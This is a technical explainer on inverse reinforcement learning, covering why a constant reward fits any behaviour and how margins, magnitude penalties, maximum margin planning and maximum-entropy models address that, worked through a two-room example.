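# Ruling out the constant reward: entropy regularization, Bayesian priors and hard margin conditions

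## Why a constant reward fits any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. An observer watches a driver or an animal, assumes that its choices serve some purpose, and looks for a reward function that would explain them. This function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in (or to each action in each situation), such that the agent's behaviour collects as large a total as possible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer writes down the reward and a learning program finds behaviour that collects it. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for it and named two uses: teaching a machine a skill from an expert's demonstrations, and finding out which reward a natural system is optimizing.

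*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes applications that range from imitation to prediction. In one project, engineers extracted an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded helicopter flights, then used them to train a remotely controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres. Other groups have used IRL to predict taxi routes and pedestrian movements. IRL is appealing partly because a reward function should carry over to new circumstances better than a record of actions does, because a small change in the environment can make a copied routine useless while the preferences behind it may still apply.

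A great many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a basic difficulty that Ng and Russell called degeneracy. The worst is a constant reward, which is equal in every state and usually zero. Under a constant reward, no behaviour is better than any other, so whatever the agent did was optimal. It fits an expert helicopter pilot and a pilot who flies straight into the ground equally well. Every IRL method therefore needs some way of avoiding the constant reward, and these ways differ in what they assume.

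### States, policies and values

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from each state to each next state under each action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The discount factor shrinks later rewards, so a reward of 1 arriving t steps from now counts as γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts as about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

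A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected discounted total reward for an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. The action-value, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted total reward for an agent that takes action a once in s and then returns to the policy. A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher value from any state. Bellman showed that a policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the action it picks has an action-value at least as high as that of each alternative. An observer can therefore test whether a policy is optimal by checking one-step departures from it instead of comparing whole policies.

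In IRL the observer knows the whole MDP except for R. In the simplest version the observer also knows the agent's complete policy, but in practice there is usually only a finite set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Arora and Doshi define the task as determining the reward function that "best explains" this evidence. Optimality alone does not define "best", as a small example shows.

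### An agent with two rooms

An agent moves between two rooms, Left and Right. At each step it receives the reward for the room it is in, x in Left and y in Right, and then chooses its next room. The choice always succeeds, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. An observer sees that the agent always chooses Right, whichever room it is in, and wants to know x and y.

An agent that is already in Right collects y forever, so V(Right) = y/(1 − 0.9) = 10y. An agent in Left collects x once and spends the rest of time in Right, so V(Left) = x + 0.9 × 10y = x + 9y. Subtracting,

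V(Right) − V(Left) = y − x.

Now compare the two actions. The agent collects the pay of its present room whatever it chooses, so the choice only affects where it will be one step later, and the discount factor applies once:

Q(s, go Right) − Q(s, go Left) = 0.9(y − x), for s = Left and for s = Right.

"Always go Right" is optimal exactly when this gap is not negative, that is, when y ≥ x. We can infer nothing else about the two numbers from the behaviour.

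The consistent set, which much of the literature calls the feasible reward set, contains every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. In this example, with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical, it is the half-plane on or above the diagonal. It includes (0, 1), which has a gap of 0.9, and (0, 0.001), which has a gap of 0.0009. It also includes (−5, −4), under which the agent chooses the lesser of two punishments. It does not include (1, 0). The constant rewards, such as (0, 0) and (3, 3), form the diagonal, which is the edge of the half-plane. Under (3, 3), both rooms have a value of 30 and the gap is zero.

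### The optimality inequalities

Ng and Russell characterized the consistent set for any MDP with finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends on the state. Write R as a column of numbers, one per state, and relabel the actions so that the observed one is action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, with one row per state, let Pₐ be the matrix for some other action a, and let I be the identity matrix. The observed policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

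(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every row. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introductory article, gives the theorem in this form. The proof takes only a few lines, and the lecture slides of Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, follow it from Bellman's test. The reward of the present state is the same for all actions and drops out of the comparison, which leaves the expected value of the next state: P₁V ≥ PₐV. The values themselves satisfy V = R + γP₁V, because the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, and substituting that into the comparison gives the theorem.

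Each row is one linear inequality on R, so n states and k actions give n(k − 1) inequalities. In the two-room example, the matrix (I − 0.9P₁)⁻¹ has rows (1, 9) and (0, 10), and both rows of P₁ − Pₐ are (−1, 1). Both rows of the product (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − 0.9P₁)⁻¹ are also (−1, 1), which gives y − x ≥ 0 again. Because the inequalities are linear, standard linear-programming software can efficiently search the set of rewards that satisfy them.

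Suppose R equals some number c in every state. The agent then collects c forever, so V is c/(1 − γ) everywhere. The probabilities in each row of a transition matrix sum to one, so the expected value of the next state is also c/(1 − γ), whichever action the agent takes. Every inequality therefore holds as 0 ≥ 0. This argument doesn't depend on the policy, the environment or the size of c, so a constant reward is in the consistent set of every policy in every MDP.

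Many accounts mention only the zero reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), for instance, writes the reward as a weighted sum of features and points out that setting all weights to zero satisfies the inequalities for every policy. Martin says more generally, in a university lecture, that a constant reward for all states explains any policy. An observer who rules out only the zero reward can therefore still end up with a constant one such as (3, 3). *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) sets R = 0 aside as degenerate and then sorts IRL problems into three regimes. The first contains the problems where no nonzero reward makes the observed policy optimal. Taken literally, that regime is empty, because a nonzero constant reward makes every policy optimal. The other two regimes are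 more useful because they distinguish policies that can be strictly better than the alternatives under some reward from policies that cannot.

Both sorts occur in the two-room building:

| Observed behaviour | Rewards that make it optimal |
|---|---|
| Always go Right | y ≥ x |
| Always go Left | x ≥ y |
| Stay in the present room | x = y only |
| Switch rooms at every step | x = y only |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | x = y only |

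Consider the agent that stays put. In Left its value is 10x and in Right it is 10y, so staying in Left is optimal only if x ≥ y and staying in Right only if y ≥ x. Both hold only when the rooms pay the same. For this agent the constant rewards are the whole consistent set, and throwing them out leaves no answer at all. The observer might conclude that the agent has no goal. But the observer might also have looked for the wrong kind of reward: if rewards can depend on the action as well as the state, a charge of 1 for moving explains the behaviour at once. So a decision taken before any data came in, about what the reward may depend on, determines whether an informative explanation exists. (Letting rewards depend on actions does not get rid of the constant. Paying c for every action in every state still fits everything.)

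### More observation does not remove it

More data would not rule out the constant reward. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note, following Russell, observers cannot identify the reward even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. The observer of the two rooms already knows the full policy and the full environment, so further recordings would add nothing. Watching the agent in other buildings could eliminate some of the rewards consistent with its behaviour, but not the constant reward, because it fits in every environment.

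Adding more demonstrators does not rule out a constant reward either. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study several imperfect demonstrators. For each one, they keep the rewards under which that demonstrator falls short of the optimum by no more than a declared amount, and they intersect these sets. They prove that adding demonstrators can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it. A constant reward always remains in it, because every demonstrator is optimal under a constant reward. They also require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, which excludes the zero reward but still allows a constant one.

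Kim and colleagues warn that a solver may return a constant reward, depending on the objective or the tie-breaking rule. In the two-room example, requiring x + y = 1 with neither number negative reduces the consistent set to a line segment from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). Many linear-programming solvers return corners, which here are the constant reward (0.5, 0.5) and the reward that separates the rooms most sharply, (0, 1). If the observer has given the solver nothing to maximize, which corner it returns depends on an implementation detail.

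### What this does to the attribution of goals

A constant reward is useless for training a machine from demonstrations, because every policy maximizes it and training on it could produce any behaviour. It raises a different problem for someone asking whether a system has a goal at all, because several formal accounts tie goals to optimality. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) defines an agent as a system together with an interpretation under which its actions are optimal given its beliefs. (A POMDP is an MDP whose state the agent cannot observe directly.) *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) equates behaving as if in perfectly rational pursuit of a goal with being an optimal policy for an environment with a success condition.

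If an account of this kind placed no restriction on the reward or the success condition, a stone would qualify as an optimizer of the zero reward, and so would a chess program and a chess program with half its code deleted. "It optimizes something" would be true of everything and therefore uninformative. The claim is informative only when the reward makes some behaviours worse than others. Attributing a reward with y > x to the agent in the two rooms predicts that it will not go Left, stay in Left if it starts there, or choose by tossing a coin, while attributing (3, 3) predicts nothing about what it will do.

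To attribute goals usefully, we must therefore restrict which rewards count, and the behaviour doesn't determine that restriction. MacDermott (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measures goal-directedness relative to a utility function (the equivalent of a reward here) or a class of utility functions. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, since any such measure only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. The constant reward shows that optimality under some reward is too weak a test for goals, but it doesn't by itself establish their stronger conclusion.

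### Two jobs for a remedy

A remedy has to exclude the constant reward, or at least keep the method from settling on it, and it has to choose among the rewards that remain. Discussions often conflate these two jobs, although success at the first guarantees little about the second. Removing the diagonal from the two-room example leaves every point with y > x, including (0, 1), (0, 0.001), (−5, −4) and (1000, 1001). These all predict the same behaviour in the two rooms, but not if a third room with reward 0.5 is added. An agent with the reward (0, 1) or (1000, 1001) still goes Right, while an agent with (0, 0.001) or (−5, −4) moves to the new room. The second job matters because a main reason for inferring a reward is the hope of carrying preferences over to new circumstances.

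A method can rule out the constant reward and still learn a worse one, as an experiment by Kim and colleagues shows. They trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five tools and gave wrong calls for the other four. They then measured how often the learned scores ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one. A constant reward gets 0.5 on this test. Their own method averaged 0.702, while a baseline built on a noisy-agent model averaged 0.323, even though the baseline's reward was not constant. These results are weak evidence about noisy-agent models in general, because the demonstrators were unusually bad and Kim and colleagues were comparing the baseline with their own method.

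The remedies fall into two families. Hard conditions remove rewards from the consistent set, for example by requiring the observed action to be strictly better than its alternatives, or better by a stated margin. Soft methods keep every reward but rank them, using a model of the agent as noisy, a prior probability for each reward, or a penalty on the size of rewards. A noise model or a prior can make the constant reward improbable. A size penalty cannot do this alone because it penalizes (3, 3) but not (0, 0), so it has to be combined with something that favours nonzero rewards. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that most sharply distinguishes the observed policy from the others. In the two rooms that means maximizing 0.9(y − x), which has no maximum unless x and y are bounded.

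## Margins and penalties on the size of the reward

In the two-room example, requiring the observed behaviour to be strictly better than an alternative means requiring y > x. In larger environments, this requirement has several versions, some stricter than others.

### Strict optimality, uniqueness and margins

If we add a third room, Middle, with reward z, and the agent still goes Right from everywhere, its policy is optimal when y ≥ x and y ≥ z. The mildest hard condition requires at least one of these inequalities to be strict, so that at least one departure from the policy would reduce the agent's return. The reward (0, 1, 1), listed in the order Left, Middle, Right, meets this condition. It explains why the agent avoids Left but not why it never enters Middle, since an agent that moved between Middle and Right would do just as well.

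A stronger condition is that the observed policy be the only optimal one. This is equivalent to the observed action having a strictly higher action-value than every alternative in every state. If an alternative tied with the observed action in any state, switching to it there would give a second policy with the same values. Conversely, an optimal policy must pick an action with the highest action-value in each state, so if only the observed actions qualify, no other policy is optimal. Uniqueness requires y > x and y > z, which rules out (0, 1, 1).

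Requiring uniqueness also excludes some agents whatever the reward. An agent that tosses a coin between two actions can never be uniquely optimal, because always taking the better of the two (or either, if they are equal) does at least as well. If rewards depend only on the state, an agent with two buttons that do the same thing can't be uniquely optimal either, whichever it presses. Komanduru and Honorio assume that there are no such duplicates.

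The strongest condition is a fixed margin, which requires the observed action to beat every alternative by at least a set amount, such as 1. A margin is useful in practice because strict inequality admits (0, 0.001), (0, 0.000001) and so on without end, which leaves no smallest acceptable reward for a program to find.

### A margin needs a scale

Without a limit on the size of the reward, a margin condition is equivalent to strict optimality, up to rescaling. The reward (0, 0.001) fails a margin of 1 and (0, 1) meets it, but the second is the first multiplied by 1000. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change how it ranks policies in any environment, so the two rewards express the same preferences. Komanduru and Honorio rely on this fact when they replace "greater than 0" with "at least 1" in every inequality. The replacement loses nothing because any strictly optimal reward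 can be scaled up until it satisfies the new inequalities.

With a limit, the margin does mean something, but what it means depends on how we measure size. The table gives the widest gap available in the two rooms under four limits. (The gap here is y − x, the difference in value between the two possible next rooms. The methods in this section leave out the discount factor of 0.9 that multiplies it in the action-values.)

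| Limit on size | Widest gap | Rewards that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| \|x\| + \|y\| at most 1 | 1 | every point between (−1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| x² + y² at most 1 | 1.41 | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| x and y both between −1 and 1 | 2 | (−1, 1) |
| x and y both between 0 and 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |

All four limits measure the reward's size from zero. The reward (1000, 1001) differs from (0, 1) only by a constant, yet scaling it so that |x| + |y| = 1 shrinks its gap from 1 to about 0.0005. Nothing in the observed behaviour justifies measuring size from zero instead of from 1000.

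Komanduru and Honorio base their guarantee on this kind of relative margin, which they call strict separability. An IRL problem is strictly separable with margin b if some reward with absolute values summing to 1 satisfies every optimality inequality by at least b. In the two rooms, b can be as high as 1. Their method finds the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies every inequality by at least 1. The zero reward cannot meet this requirement, so the method never returns it.

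The guarantee concerns an observer who has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. Suppose the estimated coefficients in the inequalities are off by at most ε. An inequality that holds by 1 under the estimates then holds in the true environment by at least 1 minus ε times the size of the learned reward. Separability keeps that size down: some reward no larger than 1/(b − ε) meets the estimated inequalities, and the method picks the smallest. The true margin is therefore at least

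1 − ε/(b − ε),

which is not negative as long as ε ≤ b/2. A problem with a small b needs a large reward to reach a margin of 1, and a large reward magnifies every error in the estimates.

How many samples m does this take? With n states, k actions, a probability of at least α of reaching each state in one step from the start, and a permitted failure probability δ, their bound is

m ≥ (64/(αb²)) × [((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² × log(4nk/δ).

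Halving b quadruples the number of samples required, which grows without limit as b approaches zero. In the conference version of the paper, Komanduru and Honorio report a requirement that grows with d² log(nk) instead of n² log(nk), where d is the largest number of nonzero entries in a row of the transition matrices. The bound is very loose for patient agents. For the two rooms, with b = 1, α = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, it requires about 27 million samples to learn that two doors work, compared with about 1,400 when γ = 0.1.

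Komanduru and Honorio used γ = 0.1 in their experiments. They compared their method with Ng and Russell's linear program on thirty random environments with five states and five actions, and thirty with seven of each. With about as many samples as the theory requires, their method made the observed policy optimal in the true environment in almost every trial, while the linear program succeeded much less often. The zero reward would also pass this test, so the linear program's failures must have been nonzero rewards for which the observed policy was not optimal in some state. These failures probably occurred because the linear program allows the margin in each inequality to be as small as zero, so a small error in the estimates can make it negative.

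### Paying the agent for whatever it does

Suppose an observer requires uniqueness, a margin of 1 and a limit of 1 on every entry of the reward. If rewards may depend on the action, a reward that is 1 for the observed action in each state and 0 for every other action satisfies all three requirements in every environment.

Under this indicator reward, an agent that follows the observed policy collects 1 at every step, so with γ = 0.9 every state has a value of 10. An agent that departs from the policy once gets 0 now and 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the next state onward. The observed action is therefore worth exactly 1 more than any alternative in every state, in any environment and for any deterministic policy. Staying in the present room, which could at best tie with other behavior under a state-based reward, is now uniquely optimal. Lying still is also uniquely optimal for a stone, if we describe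 the stone as choosing at each moment between lying still and rolling away.

This weakens the hard conditions as a test for goals. They exclude the constant reward, but the indicator reward contains only a copy of the policy, even though it makes some behaviours worse than others. An observer who has never seen the agent in a third room cannot use that reward to predict what the agent would do there.

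Making the reward depend on the state alone blocks the indicator reward, but only if the state doesn't record what the agent just did. If we describe the agent's situation as "in Left, having just stayed", a reward on states can be higher when the agent stays. Whether an agent passes the test then depends on how the observer describes its situation.

A magnitude penalty doesn't reliably help. Suppose an agent in a corridor of 51 rooms always walks to the far end and stays there. The natural explanation is that the last room gives a reward. But the first room is 50 steps away, so discounting reduces the advantage of stepping forward there to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, times the last room's reward per step. For a margin of 1 in the first room, that reward must be about 194. The indicator reward, which copies the policy, achieves the same margin with a 1 for each room, or 51 in total. A program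 that minimized the sum of absolute values subject to a margin of 1 would therefore rule out the distant goal and could select the indicator reward, because requiring the same margin everywhere favours immediate rewards.

### Ng and Russell's linear program

Ng and Russell's program combines a margin with both a limit and a penalty on size. It works with rewards on states, so the indicator reward is normally unavailable. Let P₁(s) and Pₐ(s) be the rows of the transition matrices for state s. The program is to maximize

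Σₛ minₐ [(P₁(s) − Pₐ(s))(I − γP₁)⁻¹R] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative action a, and |R(s)| ≤ Rmax for every state s.

The minimum is over the alternative actions, so the first sum adds up the observed action's lead over the best alternative in each state. The second sum is the l1 penalty, with a weight λ that the observer chooses. The constraints are the optimality inequalities and the bound on each entry. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) introduce the bound so that the margin has a maximum, then add the penalty for observers who want a sparse reward, one that is zero in most states. The slides write the bound as R(s) ≤ Rmax, but the two-room example also needs a lower bound. Without one, x could decrease indefinitely and keep widening the gap, unless λ is large enough to prevent this.

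For the agent that always goes Right, both rooms contribute y − x, and the objective is

2(y − x) − λ(|x| + |y|).

Raising y by one unit above zero adds 2 to the objective and subtracts λ, as does lowering x by one unit below zero. For every λ between 0 and 2, both changes increase the objective all the way to the bound, so the solution is always (−Rmax, Rmax). If λ is above 2, both changes reduce the objective, and the solution is (0, 0). If λ is exactly 2, every reward with x ≤ 0 ≤ y gives an objective of zero, so all of them are solutions.

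The third room makes λ's influence more gradual. Each of the three rooms now contributes y minus the larger of x and z, so the objective is 3(y − max(x, z)) − λ(|x| + |y| + |z|). Raising y gains 3 and costs λ. Lowering the pay of the other rooms gains 3 as well, but only if both go down together, which costs 2λ. In the order Left, Middle, Right, the answer is therefore

- (−Rmax, −Rmax, Rmax) for λ below 1.5,
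- (0, 0, Rmax) for λ between 1.5 and 3,
- (0, 0, 0) for λ above 3.

Depending on λ, the same behaviour can be interpreted as that of an agent that likes Right and dislikes the other rooms, one that only likes Right, or one with no preferences. An illustration from Ng and Russell's paper, reproduced in The Gradient, likewise shows that the estimated reward becomes simpler as λ increases.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive a threshold for λ above which the zero reward is always optimal. In the two rooms, this threshold is 2. They recommend a λ just below the threshold, since that gives the sparsest reward that isn't zero. Their code finds this λ by bisection. It solves the program with λ at the midpoint of an interval, then keeps the lower half if the best score is zero and the upper half otherwise. With three rooms, this gives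 (0, 0, Rmax). They advise setting Rmax to any positive number, because it changes how large the nonzero entries are but not which entries are nonzero.

This recipe is sensible if we already believe that the agent has a sparse goal. We can't use it to find out whether the agent has a goal, because it lowers λ until some preference appears. The only exceptions are agents like the one that stays put, for which every positive λ gives a zero reward and the published search would keep halving its interval forever.

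Zhu and colleagues tested the program on a 16 × 16 grid. The agent could move in four directions or stay, and on each step it had a 10% chance of moving at random. They gave the program the agent's full optimal policy, with λ = 2 and Rmax = 100. The cosine similarity between the true reward and the recovered one was 0.85, where 1 means the two are proportional. This score is hard to interpret, because adding a constant to a reward changes its cosine similarity to another. For example, the cosine similarity of the rewards (0, 1) and (−1, 1) is only 0.71, although doubling the first and subtracting 1 gives the second.

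They also computed an optimal policy for the recovered reward and found that it agreed with the original policy in 94% of states. Since the constraints force the original policy to be optimal under the recovered reward, the two policies can disagree only where actions tie, apart from rounding errors. So in about 15 of the 256 states, the recovered reward gave the agent no reason to prefer the original action over another. The program allows such ties because it maximizes the sum of the leads over all states, so a large lead in one state can make up for a lead of zero in another.

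### Why the penalty must have an opponent

A magnitude penalty alone selects the zero reward for every agent, so something else has to oppose it. Ng and Russell's program uses a margin term, and Komanduru and Honorio's method requires a margin of 1. A model of how the agent's choices depend on its reward can also oppose the penalty, because the data then count against a reward that makes all choices equally likely.

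Whether zero can win depends on the type of penalty. Replace the absolute values in the two-room objective with squares:

2(y − x) − λ(x² + y²).

Under the l2 penalty, the best y is 1/λ and the best x is −1/λ, as long as these values are within the bound. With λ = 4 the answer is (−0.25, 0.25), and with λ = 100 it is (−0.01, 0.01). No finite λ gives (0, 0), because a small enough step away from zero always gains more than it adds to the penalty. A step of 0.01 adds only 0.0001λ, and the penalty shrinks faster than the step does. Under the l1 penalty, the same step adds 0.01λ, in proportion to its length, so a large enough λ makes any step a loss.

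The l2 penalty gives a non-constant reward for any agent whose behaviour permits a preference. Its weight λ doesn't affect what the observer concludes about the agent's preferences, because rewards such as (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.01, 0.01) represent the same ones. The l1 penalty can give the constant reward, meaning "no preference", but the threshold for this depends on the arithmetic of the margin term, not on evidence about the agent.

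The two penalties also differ in the shape of the answer. With three rooms and no bound in the way, the l2 answer is (−0.75/λ, −0.75/λ, 1.5/λ). Every room gets a nonzero reward, and the three rewards sum to zero. The sum is always zero for rewards on states, because adding a constant leaves the margin term unchanged and a set of numbers has the smallest sum of squares when its average is zero. An observer who prefers an l2 penalty has thus decided that the average state is neutral, while one who prefers an l1 penalty and a λ just below the threshold has decided that most states are. (Both penalties also have a reading as priors, in which these decisions become statements about which rewards are probable.)

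### Liking Right or disliking Left

With the margin fixed at y − x ≥ 1 in the original two rooms, the smallest possible value of |x| + |y| is 1. The reward (0, 1), for an agent that likes Right, reaches this minimum. So do (−1, 0), for an agent that dislikes Left, and every point on the line segment between them. The l1 penalty therefore rules out (3, 4) and (−5, −4) but leaves all the rewards on that segment tied.

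The tie doesn't matter while the agent stays in the two rooms, but adding a third room with a reward of 0.5, or a door out of the building to where the agent receives no reward, would again separate the explanations. An agent in Right would lose reward by leaving under (0, 1), but would be indifferent under (−1, 0). Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference if the agent must always be in one of the rooms, but it can determine whether the agent leaves when there is a door.

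An l2 penalty breaks the tie in the middle, at (−0.5, 0.5). An l1 penalty can break it if there are enough rooms, but the resulting reward depends on how the observer divides up the building. Suppose the observer models Right as two rooms, and going Right leads to each with equal probability. Raising the reward of both rooms by 1 widens the gap by 1 and adds 2 to the penalty, while lowering the reward of Left by 1 widens the gap by the same amount and adds only 1. Under the smallest reward, the agent therefore dislikes Left. If the observer splits Left in two instead, the agent likes Right, even though its behavior is the same.

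The resulting reward can also depend on how the program is coded. In the main version of their program, Zhu and colleagues let rewards range from −Rmax to Rmax, but the code in their appendix that tunes λ sets the lower limit at zero. For the two rooms, the main version with λ below 2 gives (−Rmax, Rmax), while the appendix version gives (0, Rmax), so Left no longer has a negative reward.

### Maximum margin planning

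The methods so far assume that the agent never makes a mistake. Suppose the recordings show that it once went Left where it usually goes Right. If we treat both choices as optimal, only constant rewards fit the recordings, and no reward can satisfy a hard margin.

Zhu and colleagues encounter a version of this problem on a 48 × 48 grid, where an agent collects a reward that then reappears somewhere else. Only a trivial reward function makes the whole recording of 2,022 moves optimal. They cut the recording at each of the 48 relocations, require optimality only within each segment and only in the states the agent visited there, and recover every reward location. But they supplied the relocation times themselves, and an observer who doesn't know when the goal changed would first have to infer them.

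In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) instead allow violations but penalize them. They wanted robots to plan routes as an expert would. Their reward is a sum of features, such as slope or vegetation, weighted by a vector w. Their condition differs from a fixed margin in two ways.

The required margin grows with the difference between an alternative route and the expert's. A loss function measures that difference, for example by counting the places the alternative visits that the expert did not. The reward for the expert's route must exceed the reward for each alternative by at least that alternative's loss, so the margin is much larger for a route that goes somewhere else entirely than for one that differs in one place.

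The other is a slack variable, written ζ, which makes up any shortfall. For a single demonstration the method minimizes

½‖w‖² + Cζ

subject to: (reward of the expert's route) + ζ ≥ (reward of any route) + (loss of that route).

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and C is the penalty per unit of slack. (Ratliff and colleagues also allow a penalty on the square of ζ.) The zero reward satisfies the condition if ζ is as large as the greatest possible loss, so maximum margin planning is already a soft method and doesn't forbid the zero reward.

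Let the weights be the rewards for the two rooms, x for Left and y for Right, without discounting, and suppose the observer records three moves, all to Right. The loss is the number of moves that differ from the demonstrator's. A route with j moves to Left has a total reward j(y − x) lower than the demonstration's and a loss of j, so no slack is needed once y − x reaches 1. The solution (x, y) is (−0.5, 0.5) if C is at least 1/6 and (−3C, 3C) if C is smaller. As C falls, the solution shrinks towards zero, but it reaches zero only when C = 0 and slack carries no penalty.

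If the last of the three moves is to Left instead, a hard margin has no solution. Maximum margin planning still gives (−0.5, 0.5) if C is at least 0.5, and (−C, C) if C is smaller. With C = 0.1, the reward is (−0.3, 0.3) for three moves to Right, and (−0.1, 0.1) for two to Right and one to Left. The inferred preference is therefore weaker when the evidence for it is weaker, which was not possible with any of the hard conditions.

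In one experiment, Ratliff and colleagues trained the method on satellite images with a single example route. When the example kept to a road, the planner followed roads in an area it had not seen, and when the example kept to the trees, it stayed among the trees. They also tried a classifier that predicted the expert's next step directly from local features. It was right 70 to 85% of the time but produced poor routes, presumably because one wrong step can spoil a route. These results show that the learned rewards carry over to new maps with the same features, but not that they were the expert's own. Ratliff and colleagues say they aim to mimic behaviour and take no position on whether a true reward exists.

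Fast route-finding algorithms such as A* require every step to have a negative reward, so Ratliff and colleagues impose that restriction when they use one. With a margin of 1, the restriction gives a reward just below (−1, 0) in the two-room example. The agent then dislikes Left instead of liking Right only because of the algorithm's requirement.

They also suggest penalizing the distance from a weight vector that the designer believes in, instead of the distance from zero. If the designer's guess is (0, 1) and C, the penalty on slack, is small, the answer stays close to (0, 1) whatever the agent does. The method then falls back on the designer's guess instead of the constant reward. C determines how soon the demonstrations override that guess, but it has no stated connection to how often the agent makes mistakes.

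## Modelling the agent as noisy: maximum-entropy inference

Unlike maximum margin planning, a probability model of the agent specifies how often the agent makes mistakes. The observer can use such a model to calculate how probable a recording is under each reward. A reward that makes the recording improbable explains it poorly, even if the recorded behaviour is optimal under that reward. The observer can then reject the constant reward because it predicts the recording badly, without needing a rule against it.

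The most popular model of this kind, according to Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rests on a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes put forward in 1957. When several probability distributions agree with everything we know, Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy tells us to choose the one with the highest entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

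where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is. With natural logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.33, and a coin with two heads has zero. Any distribution with less than the maximum entropy would make the outcome more predictable than our knowledge justifies.

Gleave and Toyer also mention a game-theoretic justification. A forecaster announces a distribution, then an adversary picks the true one from those consistent with the known facts. The forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The maximum-entropy forecast minimizes the worst-case expected loss.

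### From matched features to a reward

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the principle to the paths an agent takes. It describes each path ζ by a list of feature counts f_ζ, such as the miles of motorway and the number of left turns on a drive. The reward of the path is θ·f_ζ, the sum of the counts weighted by θ. In the two-room example, the features are the numbers of visits to Left and Right, and the weights are x and y.

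The recordings give an average feature count, f̃. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that if rewards are weighted sums of features, two agents with the same average counts earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. A learner that matches f̃ can therefore do as well as the demonstrator without knowing the demonstrator's reward. But many distributions over paths have the same average counts.

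Suppose an observer repeatedly records an agent making two moves, and on average 1.8 of the two lead to Right. Here are three distributions that match this average:

| Path | All or nothing | Never Left twice | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, Right | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Right, Left | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Left, Right | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Left, Left | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Entropy | 0.325 | 0.639 | 0.650 |

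The "all or nothing" distribution implies that the agent never mixes rooms, and the "never Left twice" distribution implies that one visit to Left prevents another. The average of 1.8 supports neither claim. The two moves are independent in the maximum-entropy distribution.

To find this distribution in general, we maximize the entropy subject to two constraints: the expected feature counts must equal f̃, and the probabilities must sum to one. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint (θ for the counts, μ for the sum) and looks for a point where the derivatives of the following expression are zero:

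−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) + θ·(Σ P(ζ) f_ζ − f̃) + μ(Σ P(ζ) − 1).

Differentiating with respect to the probability of one path gives

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + μ = 0,

and solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f_ζ).

The probability of a path is therefore proportional to the exponential of its reward. In the table, replacing one Right with a Left divides the probability by 9, so y − x must be log 9, or about 2.20.

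This derivation does not assume that the agent is trying to collect a reward. The numbers in θ are multipliers that enforce feature matching, and the observer interprets them as rewards afterwards. Gleave and Toyer call this interpretation "(somewhat) justified" because the equations for the resulting policy closely resemble those for an agent that maximizes reward.

We still need the value of θ. The average log-probability of the recorded paths is

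L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ),

and its gradient is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ,

the observed feature counts minus the counts that the model predicts. If the agent visits Right more often than predicted, the observer raises y. The gradient is zero exactly when the counts match, so the weights that make the recordings most probable are also the ones that solve the maximum-entropy problem. L has no false peaks, and a program can climb it step by step. The number of paths doubles with every move in the two rooms, but Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them. They work backwards from the last step, much as planning programs compute values.

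Gleave and Toyer point out that the likelihood also makes sense when the reward is not a weighted sum of features, for instance when a neural network computes it. The maximum-entropy argument then no longer applies, but they report that the method still works well in practice.

### Random environments and causal entropy

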